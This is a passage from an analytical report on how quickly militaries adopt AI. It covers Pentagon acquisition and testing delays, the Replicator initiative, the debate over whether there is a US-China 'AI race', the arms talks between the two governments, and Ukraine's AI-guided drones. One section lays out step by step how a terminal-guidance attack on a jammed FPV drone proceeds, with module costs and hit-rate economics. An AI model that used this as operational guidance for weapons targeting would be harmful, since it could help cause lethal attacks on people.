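Software also needs a security authorisation, known as an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that authorisation usually takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, and that the Army may need one approval for its office network and another for devices in the field. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its staff get the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which is at most a third of the usual wait.

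Testing also slows adoption. Government testers must use data that the contractor did not train the system on, a sound rule that stops it from passing because it has already seen the answers. But each service also sets its own standard of evidence. Courtney imagines that the Air Force has approved software for predicting faults in aircraft engines and that the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again, and would not even have to read the Air Force's results.

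Until recently, military buyers also had little guidance on AI. GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how to acquire it. The department, Army, Navy and Air Force agreed to write some. In spring 2025, GAO still listed the three services' guidance as unfinished, partly because they were waiting for the department to write its guidance first.

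These stages delay AI for different reasons. Security officials and testers can refuse a system, so they are the kind of brake that matters to the slow-diffusion thesis, while a long wait for money delays a system without subjecting it to any review. GAO blames much of the delay on haste, because the Pentagon awards very large contracts on incomplete knowledge and then spends years dealing with the consequences. The Navy, for example, committed more than $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had finished their basic design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

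The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows that a slow programme can also be careless. IVAS is a headset meant to overlay digital information on a soldier's view in close combat. The Army has made three attempts at it since 2018, in a programme worth an estimated $1.8 billion, and has yet to field a working version. The Army produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two designs, but they don't meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage, apart from some that it may use for tests.

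The Space Force spent even longer on OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites. It cancelled the programme in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion, because it doubted that OCX could deliver enough in time. It will upgrade the old ground system instead, and it can't make full use of some of the most advanced features of satellites already in orbit.

GAO picked these programmes as examples of waste for a congressional subcommittee on government efficiency, so they are not typical. The 12-year figure is better evidence because it covers major programmes in general. GAO also notes that defence leaders and Congress have called for faster delivery for several years, with limited effect. This counts against the view that fear of a rival is enough to speed up an army.

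### Replicator

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative, which aimed to avoid the usual delays and field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, mainly with a war against China in mind. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and some would come from companies outside the traditional defence industry. Replicator is a good test of the slow-adoption argument because senior leaders wanted the systems, named the threat and set a deadline.

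Horowitz helped to drive the Replicator initiative as a Pentagon official and later described it to Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. The Pentagon had to move about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget, less than $1 billion, from other uses to pay for the first round. This took more than 40 briefings to Congress, many of them by the deputy secretary of defence. Horowitz thinks congressional oversight is important but concludes that the budget system can't keep pace with the technology or with China. He admits that he is biased about Replicator, but he puts much of the blame on spending rules and none on doubts about the weapons' safety.

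Paul Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that Replicator yielded only hundreds of systems. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a full count, so the exact shortfall is uncertain.

Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also blames the supply of parts. Small military drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The US military doesn't want to depend on its main rival, so it buys much more expensive American drones, many of which still contain Chinese components. Horowitz's rule that commercial technology spreads quickly therefore doesn't hold for buyers who object to where it comes from, and in this case rivalry with China slowed American adoption.

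The Pentagon responded to the shortfall by setting much larger targets. It has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. When Scharre wrote in June 2026, the Army was acquiring 50,000, and the industry needed to meet the new targets did not yet exist on a large scale. Meeting them wouldn't necessarily mean that the Army had adopted AI, because most drones still have a human pilot or use simple automation such as following a set route.

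Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, but it delivered hundreds of systems in about two years, while a major programme would expect to take 12 years to deliver anything. This shows that the Pentagon is slow by the standard of its own ambitions, but that determined leaders can speed it up. The military had earlier taken years to respond properly to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, but after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, it fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. But American soldiers were dying for lack of those vehicles, which were also a much simpler technology than AI.

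### Officers who doubt the machine and officers who fear it

With faster paperwork, the officers who have to use AI would still be cautious. Horowitz expects commanders to trust a system that is easy to use and behaves in ways they can predict and explain. Large AI models are easy to use, but even their developers often can't explain or predict what they do.

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in an October 2025 interview that senior American officers strongly believe in keeping humans "in the loop", although official policy doesn't require it. He attributes this to healthy scepticism. AI systems make mistakes, and good test results can't show how a system will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Scharre hears similar doubts from Chinese officers.

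This is the impression of a well-placed observer, and it is better evidence of what officers say than of what they would do in a crisis. Air defence is a better guide to their behaviour. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had systems that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once a person has switched on the automatic mode. Scharre says they have seldom used this mode in combat. In 2003 the Patriot air defence system was involved in attacks on friendly forces, which gave officers a good reason to be wary. But they may also have had few occasions to use the automatic mode, since it is meant for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and few American ships or bases faced such an attack for most of that period.

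Scharre also thinks that armies are conservative because they can't know what works until they fight. Sullivan starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that armies will assume the worst and hurry. Both reactions seem plausible, but in different people. A defence secretary who worries about falling behind China may hurry, while a ship's captain who would have to explain the destruction of a friendly aircraft may wait. Whose preference prevails depends partly on whether the captain is free to leave the system switched off.

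Caution also affects long-term plans. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that Britain's Royal Air Force does not expect an autonomous fighter aircraft to be viable before 2040, an estimate he thought might be "ultra conservative". Horowitz bets that armed forces underestimate how quickly AI will improve. But he thinks they may be right about how long the aircraft will take to design and build, so the RAF's date could still turn out to be accurate.

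Other officers resist a machine because they expect it to work. The X-47B was an experimental American jet that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. The US military never funded it for production, which Horowitz treats as a case of bureaucratic resistance. Scharre explains that deck space is limited, so every drone on a carrier takes the place of a crewed fighter. The Navy turned its carrier drone into a tanker, which refuels the fighters instead of replacing them. Scharre thinks it did this to save pilots' jobs, and gave up the longer reach of a stealthy combat drone.

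The Navy's submarine force, by contrast, largely welcomed undersea robots, which add to what a submarine can do without replacing it. Scharre finds the same selectiveness in other services. Each service took the parts of the technology that fitted its idea of itself. The Army was the first to accept automated take-off and landing, and it let enlisted soldiers control drones. The Air Force resisted both, because it thought of the people who controlled drones as pilots. But the Air Force was quick to fly its drones from bases in the United States, while the Army sent its operators to Iraq and Afghanistan, so at any time about two thirds of the Army's operators were at home between deployments and not flying.

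Scharre and Horowitz are inferring motives here, and a navy may also want tankers because its fighters need fuel. But if their inference is right, better AI will not remove all of the resistance. Officers who doubt that a system works should accept it as it improves, but pilots who fear for their jobs will have more reason to worry.

### The contest over who can adopt

Because of these obstacles, Scharre describes the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition". He rejects the term "arms race" because scholars reserve it for two rivals that drive each other to unusually high military spending, and by one count AI made up only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the country that used AI better across its economy to gain the advantage, and Scharre applies the same reasoning to armed forces.

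Suppose the best Chinese lab is a year behind the best American one, and the US military takes five years to start using a new model. If the Chinese military took four years, both militaries would have equally good AI in service at the same time. Scharre calls five years a charitable estimate of how far the US military trails the frontier and thinks ten may be closer. With either delay, a lead of six to twelve months between labs makes almost no difference on the battlefield.

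Some historical evidence supports this view. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. Most of these wars were therefore between armies with similar equipment, and Scharre concludes that methods matter more than having the newest weapons.

If adoption decides the contest, governments have less reason to rush into developing new models for military use and more reason to remove whatever slows adoption, including testing and security checks as well as wasteful budgeting. Scharre praises recent efforts to cut red tape but wants the Pentagon to set limits on AI systems and train the people who use them. A leader in more of a hurry could take the same diagnosis as a reason to drop the tests.

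### A shorter route for software

Most of this evidence concerns large weapons, so it may not apply as well to AI, which is software and can be installed without building a shipyard. GAO criticises Pentagon policy for treating iterative development, in which a programme delivers a basic product early and then keeps improving it, as a method mainly for software. GAO wants every weapon programme to use this method, but for now software has an official route that tanks and ships lack.

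Armed forces have already adopted some AI quickly. Scharre thinks the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 was probably the first significant use of large language models on the battlefield, through Maven. That was little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, well short of his own estimate of a five- to ten-year lag. More than a million Pentagon staff have also used the AI models on its networks, but that figure doesn't measure how much work they do with them.

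Software can also change weapons that an army already owns. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American drone. An autonomous version would look the same, since only its software would differ. He told Schneider that the war in Ukraine has shown that the "truck", the vehicle that carries a weapon, sometimes matters much less than its "brain". If so, the 12 years needed for a new aircraft are a poor guide to how soon existing aircraft could fly themselves.

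But software can also be slow. OCX was mostly software, and the programme ran for 13 years before the Space Force gave up on it. It had many of the burdens of a large weapons programme because it had to control a satellite network that the armed forces depend on. A language model that summarises reports has few of those burdens. Speed seems to depend on how much a program has to connect to and how much would stop working if it failed.

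Small projects can move quickly and still fail to spread. In 2021 the US Navy's Fifth Fleet created Task Force 59, which deployed commercial unmanned boats with AI that flagged unusual activity at sea. According to Courtney, the task force deliberately bypassed the normal purchasing process and greatly shortened the time between a need and a solution. But the project suited the Navy's work at sea, and the other services could not readily adopt it without substantial re-engineering.

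The argument that armed forces adopt technology slowly is therefore strong for new aircraft, drone swarms and any use of AI that would change who commands, but much weaker for decision-support software, which proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. This software runs on computers the armed forces already have, draws on commercial models and does not change officers' ranks or job titles, so it meets the least resistance even though its errors can kill people. The main formal obstacles are security authorisation and testing, which take months rather than years, and the Pentagon's leaders can shorten much of that time by order.

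## The case that the AI race is mainly a political argument

American officials often cite the race with China when they want to shorten a test or drop a rule on AI. Some lawyers and policy analysts think this is a bad reason. They accept that the two countries compete, but argue that nobody can win the competition the way one wins a race, and that calling it a race mostly helps companies and politicians get rid of rules they already disliked. If these critics are right, much of the pressure on institutional brakes comes from Washington rather than Beijing, and the American government could ease it without waiting for China.

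### A contest that nobody can finish

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of the landing that ended the race to the Moon. A state that invents a weapon has an advantage only until its rival copies it, so they think an American lead would be worth having but would not last. To make it last, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They want politicians who talk about winning to say openly whether they mean this.

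They also argue that a leader who speeds up can help its rival catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, which had been the main open question. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. Competitors can also read a leader's papers, hire its researchers, or train their own models on its models' answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

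A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories, capital and unwritten skill. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because so much of the knowledge spreads through papers and online access to models. But using AI in war also takes unwritten skill, which an army builds over years of learning to fight with drones and software, so a lead in adoption might last longer than a lead in models.

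Arbel and Tokson's argument is least certain if AI systems start to build better AI systems. They argue that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that the need for hardware and electricity would slow the leader. Suppose instead that each side's AI doubles in ability every four months and China is eight months behind. American AI is then always four times as capable, but China still reaches each level eight months later. The lead would settle the contest only if the United States could do something irreversible in those eight months, or if its AI sped up its own improvement enough to lengthen China's delay.

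Even if the AI competition has no end, falling behind can be dangerous at particular moments. In a war over Taiwan, each side would fight with the weapons it had at the time, so a lead that would have disappeared a year later could decide the outcome. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, rejects the idea of a race as an oversimplification but wants the United States to keep a lead in hacking. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), he said it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and could test it on American cyber defences.

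In *The Great AI Game*, a paper by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) in cooperation with the Ministry of Defence, Späth (2026) also questions the idea of a single race, but only for countries other than the two great powers. He argues that most countries can get good enough AI without building leading models, because open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best within months. For the United States and China, however, he thinks that being first does matter, and that models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the leader's advantage comes from what it does before others catch up or from hardware that they lack.

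James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis objects to the term "AI arms race" partly because nobody agrees on what to measure. Before the First World War, European governments could count each other's battleships. For AI, governments could measure military systems in use, research spending or business adoption, and with so many measures, an analyst can support almost any conclusion. Lewis also argues that AI is a software tool and not a weapon, but this is a less convincing reason to dismiss military competition. Radar is not a weapon either, but an air force without it would be at a great disadvantage.

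### What people ask for in the name of the race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation asked Congress to fund the programme and let the government sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but it did not ask for fewer rules.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the argument focused more on regulation. He cancelled an order by Joe Biden that had required AI companies to report basic safety information, and a few days later told officials to change policies that might hold back AI. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan aimed for global dominance in AI, compared the task to the space race and promised to cut red tape.

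Other people have used the race to support quite different requests.

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| The congressional commission, November 2024 | Public funding for a programme to reach AGI |
| Senator Ted Cruz, May 2025 | No European-style regulation of AI developers |
| Technology lobbyists, 2025 | A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI |
| The White House, July 2025 | Fewer federal rules |
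| The Trump administration generally | More energy production |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 2026 | Faster military adoption, even if AI does not reliably do what people intend |

Lewis thinks politicians usually talk of an arms race to get more spending, to criticise whoever is in office, or to call for measures against the danger. The last use shows that the language does not always favour companies. Someone who believes a dangerous race is under way could ask for a treaty, as campaigners against nuclear weapons did.

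The argument about racing China favoured companies in the campaign against state AI laws. The leader of a technology trade group called a ten-year ban on such laws important in the race, and a lobbyist warned that different rules in each state would slow the country down. Advertisers told voters not to let China "get the upper hand". Many of the laws at risk covered matters such as hiring discrimination, which have little to do with Chinese power. The argument failed in Congress, where the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which left the decision to judges.

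Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the arms race has become a way to boost the industry, avoid safety and security scrutiny of military AI, and win government favours with unsubstantiated promises about what the technology will do. Hegseth's words partly support her. He openly accepted less safety for more speed, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI do what people intend). But this does not show that he wanted to help the industry, since a defence secretary who sincerely feared China might say the same.

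### Signs of a pretext

People who gain from the race argument may still believe it, and it may still be true. Policies that would do nothing to beat China are better evidence that the argument is a pretext. For example, the White House's AI Action Plan called for deleting references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal guidance on AI safety. It is hard to see how this would help American labs stay ahead of Chinese ones.

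Officials also claim a large American lead, which is hard to reconcile with their hurry. Trump has said that the United States is leading China "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China trails substantially. In the race model, a large lead allows the leader to take more precautions and still win, so officials who believed in both the race and the lead could allow more testing. They might answer that the lead is fragile, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 four months after OpenAI's o1 would support that answer.

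The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 put the defence of the American homeland ahead of deterring China and called for strength without confrontation. Biden's 2022 strategy had made China the main challenge for American planners. Yet in the same month as the new strategy, Hegseth told the armed forces that military AI would be a race and that speed would win it. If fear of China alone explained this urgency, it should have eased as China became a lower priority. But China was still the second priority, and a government can give a rival lower priority while fearing one of its weapons.

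Trade policy was also inconsistent. The United States eased some controls on AI chips around the time of the May 2026 summit, according to DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. A government that expected a winner-take-all race would have had good reason not to ease them.

R. David Edelman, a technology policy specialist at MIT who worked in the Obama White House, told the Brookings podcast that in the United States the race is more a "rationalization of policy", a reason politicians give afterwards. He thinks competition with China does not drive most American AI policy. But he thinks the race is more deeply built into China's politics and economy, which makes it harder to treat as an American invention.

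The critics' case is strongest for civilian rules. Many companies and politicians would have opposed state AI laws even if China had no AI industry, and mentioning China made their position easier to defend. The case is weaker for the armed forces, whose job is to prepare for rivals. Pentagon officials may misjudge how good Chinese drones are, but they would worry about them without any lobbying.

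### China's emphasis on use

Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Its leaders take AI very seriously, but they care more about getting it into factories, schools, hospitals and government offices than about reaching AGI first. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would probably have put more emphasis on reaching AGI.

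This weakens the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project, which the American government began because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. If the Chinese government is not trying to be first to AGI, an American government crash programme would mostly compete with American companies. But Chan acknowledges that some founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that Chinese leaders also use competitive language. Their latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

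China is just as much a military rival if it focuses on using AI. If armies gain more from adopting AI than from owning the best model, as Scharre argues, China's approach may be more useful in a war. Chan expects China to innovate faster than the United States in robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. China has the largest supply of robot parts and many factories where robots can work, and the data they collect there helps engineers improve the next generation. An army could use many of the same sensors, motors and batteries.

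### What China's army buys and what its experts worry about

China's government encourages companies and universities to share their technology with the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described a shift towards "informationised" warfare, which depends on networks and data, and said that "intelligentised" warfare, which depends on AI, was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

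Purchasing records show that the Chinese military was in fact buying AI. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military at the time. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by other CSET researchers, examined nearly 3,000 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and universities among the suppliers, alongside the state-owned arms makers. So military-civil fusion seems to have brought in new suppliers, although the older state firms remain important.

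Like the Pentagon's contracts, these public notices are weak evidence that soldiers use AI. They leave out secret programmes, which may include some of the most advanced work. They can also exaggerate progress, because suppliers have an incentive to describe ordinary software as AI.

Chinese military writing is less confident about AI than the official speeches. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, draws on dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers worried about a shortage of good military data, weak sensors and communications, networks that an enemy could attack, and the difficulty of testing AI. Some doubted that commanders could trust systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The Pentagon has many of the same problems. The Chinese writers may have exaggerated, since an engineer who wants money for better sensors has a reason to call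 the present ones inadequate. But their complaints are so varied that they are unlikely to all be pleas for funding.

The Chinese army also has less recent experience of war than the American one, having not fought a major war since 1979. It therefore has little combat data of its own and few officers who have seen how a system fails under fire. Communist Party control may be another obstacle. Lonergan notes that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible danger to the party's security as well as to international security. Leaders who insist on the party's command of the army have a reason to be careful with weapons that choose their own targets, though they may like software that lets headquarters watch every unit.

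All this makes it unwise to assume that China's army will adopt AI quickly just because its government can order it to. But it also doesn't support the view that Chinese military AI is mainly American rhetoric.

### A belief that makes itself true

People who believe in the race can accept many of these criticisms and still think their country should compete. If Chinese leaders believe they are in a race, they may act accordingly, and an American president can't stop them by calling the idea a mistake.

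Arbel and Tokson accept that the AI race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. When one state invests in military AI to protect itself, its rival may take this as preparation for an attack and invest more, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In the late 1950s, the United States built missiles in response to a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

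Edelman wonders whether American restrictions have already strengthened the Chinese politicians and officials who wanted an expensive, fully domestic chip industry, but thinks we may never know. Without the restrictions, Xi would still have called for such an industry, but he might not have found enough support at home to pay for it.

Critics and believers draw different lessons from the security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the American government should stop encouraging the fear and aim for AI that is more reliable and safer, as well as more capable. A believer could answer that China's factories, drones and contracts would still exist if Americans stopped talking about a race. Slowing down alone would be risky if the other side kept going. But two governments can discuss a belief they share, and both have a reason to do so if each is partly reacting to a misreading of the other's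 intentions.

### Limits that both governments accepted

Competition between the United States and China has not prevented every restraint on AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little, since neither government had announced any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The agreement also did not rule out using AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack or advise them how to respond.

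Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 added little. The Next Web reported that officials were considering regular talks on AI risk but had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary said that a new board for trade talks seemed to leave AI and military technology "outside the room". A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the two leaders with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

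During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. But both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology sector to slow development, Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported. Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

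Lonergan does not count these steps as arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. She compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that helped rivals communicate and avoid an accidental war. Edelman gives the example of an air-defence system that uses AI and might shoot down a plane without either government being able to explain what had happened. Each side would suspect the worst, and would have less time than in the past to find out what happened. A working communication channel could help in such a crisis without slowing anyone's adoption of AI.

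The US and Chinese militaries' crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry's statement, in the Global Times article *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, mentions the need to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation but does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) was less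 specific. It said Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention military decisions. The evidence for the military part of the agreement is therefore mainly Bessent's statement.

These talks count against some claims by both critics and believers. Lewis wrote that neither side was willing to enter security negotiations, which is no longer true. Arbel and Tokson argued that international agreements on military AI are inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI wins", negotiated anyway. He may not take the race as literally as he says, or he may believe in it and still want to avoid a disaster.

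The subjects of the talks fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals are more likely to show restraint when a disaster would ruin them both. A nuclear launch, a major military operation and a loss of human control over AI all threaten both countries. The leaders have announced no limit on software that picks targets for a human to approve, or on how quickly an army may deploy it. Bessent's promise of human involvement could cover such software, but having one person approve hundreds of targets a day would also count as human involvement.

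*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be difficult even if both wanted to. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an engineer could remove the approval step with a software update.

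## How fast armies adopt AI in wartime: Ukraine, Russia and Israel

The United States and China can hold talks about military AI because they are not fighting each other. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting a full-scale war since February 2022, and Israel used AI to choose targets during its war in Gaza. If military pressure can override institutional brakes, it should have done so in these wars. All three armies brought AI into combat, but how fast they did so depends on whether one counts drones, drones that carry AI, or updates to software soldiers already use.

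### Millions of drones, and the few that carry AI

Ukraine's most common armed drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers while watching its camera feed through goggles. Most FPVs carry explosives and crash into their target. Ukraine also makes bomber, reconnaissance and long-range drones.

| Year | Drones of all kinds | Drones or kits known to carry AI |
|---|---|---|
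| 2024 | About 2.2 million made | 10,000 on order |
| 2025 | More than 4 million made | More than 50,000 guidance kits from one company |
| 2026 | More than 7 million planned in April, 10 million in a later target | No overall count |

The first total comes from OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw. Wall (2026), in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, attributes the figure for 2025 and the April plan to the Ukrainian defence ministry. The later target appears in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026).

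In October 2026 Ukraine's defense ministry announced that deliveries of FPV drones to it were almost 3.7 times those of 2025, a rise of almost 270 per cent, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026). Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, overstates the rise in its headline and misdescribes the ministry's purchases as the country's production. Purchases can grow faster than production if the ministry buys a larger share of what the factories make.

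The government paid for most of this growth. OSW puts the 2025 budget for Ukrainian-made drones at about $18.5 billion, with roughly $5 billion more added in July. For 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones. Private investors put far less into Ukrainian defence technology companies, about $129 million in 2025 according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), although some deals were secret.

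Very little of the money went on AI at first. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of that year's production. According to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance kits by the end of 2025. That was enough for a little over 1 per cent of the drones made that year. The total share was higher because other companies also sold kits, but the newspaper's reporter, who had visited units and factories over 18 months, still found drones under full human control "far more abundant".

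The share has probably risen a good deal since then. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 AI systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have AI, but doesn't say how many have it now. In United24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*, the head of one guidance-kit maker predicted that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months. The ministry has published nothing that confirms this happened.

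### How terminal guidance works

Jamming gave Ukraine its main reason to put AI in drones. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that connect a drone to its pilot. Russian units place portable jammers that each cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so a drone often loses contact just before it arrives. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may have a delay of two or three seconds, which is too long to hit a moving truck.

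Terminal guidance lets software fly this last stretch. An attack with VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, goes as follows:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches the strength of the signal. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.
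3. The pilot finds a target in the camera image, confirms it and locks the software onto it.
4. The software steers the drone down to the target. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works, but the drone no longer needs them.

A similar module from a company called The Fourth Law consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame while another controls the flight. A neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves.

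The pilot still decides what to attack, so the software does a much narrower job than the phrase "AI weapon" suggests. But the time between the decision and the explosion is growing. NORDA's kit could initially lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 from 2,000. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the shorter distance in 14 seconds and the longer one in 72. A civilian could walk up to the target in that time, and a pilot who has lost the link to the drone can't call off the attack.

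### Hit rates and who reports them

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. People from several military organisations and companies put the rate at 70 to 80 per cent with terminal guidance. These are estimates from interviews, not results of a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. A success means a hit within a "reasonable" distance of the aiming point, so a drone may reach a tank but miss the weak spot that would destroy it.

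In tests, The Fourth Law's module hit the target in all of its first ten launches, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. A system with a true hit rate of three in four would hit all ten only about 6 per cent of the time. So the module may be better than the interviews suggest, or the tests may have been easier than combat.

Technicians, including a captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's 13th Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This need not contradict the other figures. A skilled pilot with a clear signal can pick the best spot to hit on a tank, but can do nothing once a jammer cuts the link. The software helps most when pilots are inexperienced or jamming is heavy, and both are common in Ukraine.

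The price explains why commanders want the technology, even if the real gain is smaller than reported. United24 Media gives $448 as the price of an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module. The same drone without it would cost roughly $375. Each hit costs about $2,500 with the plain drone at a 15 per cent success rate, and about $600 with the guided drone at 75 per cent. If guidance raised the rate only to 30 per cent, a hit would still cost only about $1,500.

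Strike counts also give a rough check on how far guidance had spread. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is about one strike for every five drones made that year. The comparison is crude, because a bomber can strike many times and a reconnaissance drone never strikes. But there would probably have been far more strikes if most FPVs had carried guidance that worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

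### Finding the targets

A drone can lock onto a target only after somebody has found it. Ukrainian units use Delta, the defence ministry's combat system, to share what they see. It combines information from drones and other sensors into a common picture of the battlefield. The armed forces increasingly require new drones to connect to such systems, and foreign companies have adapted.

Delta's video module, Vezha, uses AI from the Avengers Labs platform. The ministry says the AI detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in the video and takes 2.2 seconds to find a single piece. It does not say how often the AI mistakes something else for enemy equipment, which matters more for the safety of civilians near the front. Developers train the models on 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Forces News reports that Ukraine's archive of drone footage amounted to 228 years of video in 2024.

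Software of this kind spread earlier than AI in drones. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ukraine used Palantir's tools to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson in November 2022, less than nine months after the invasion began. FPV drones with terminal guidance did not become common until 2025. This order fits Horowitz's theory, because officers could use the software without changing how they fought, and Palantir had already built it.

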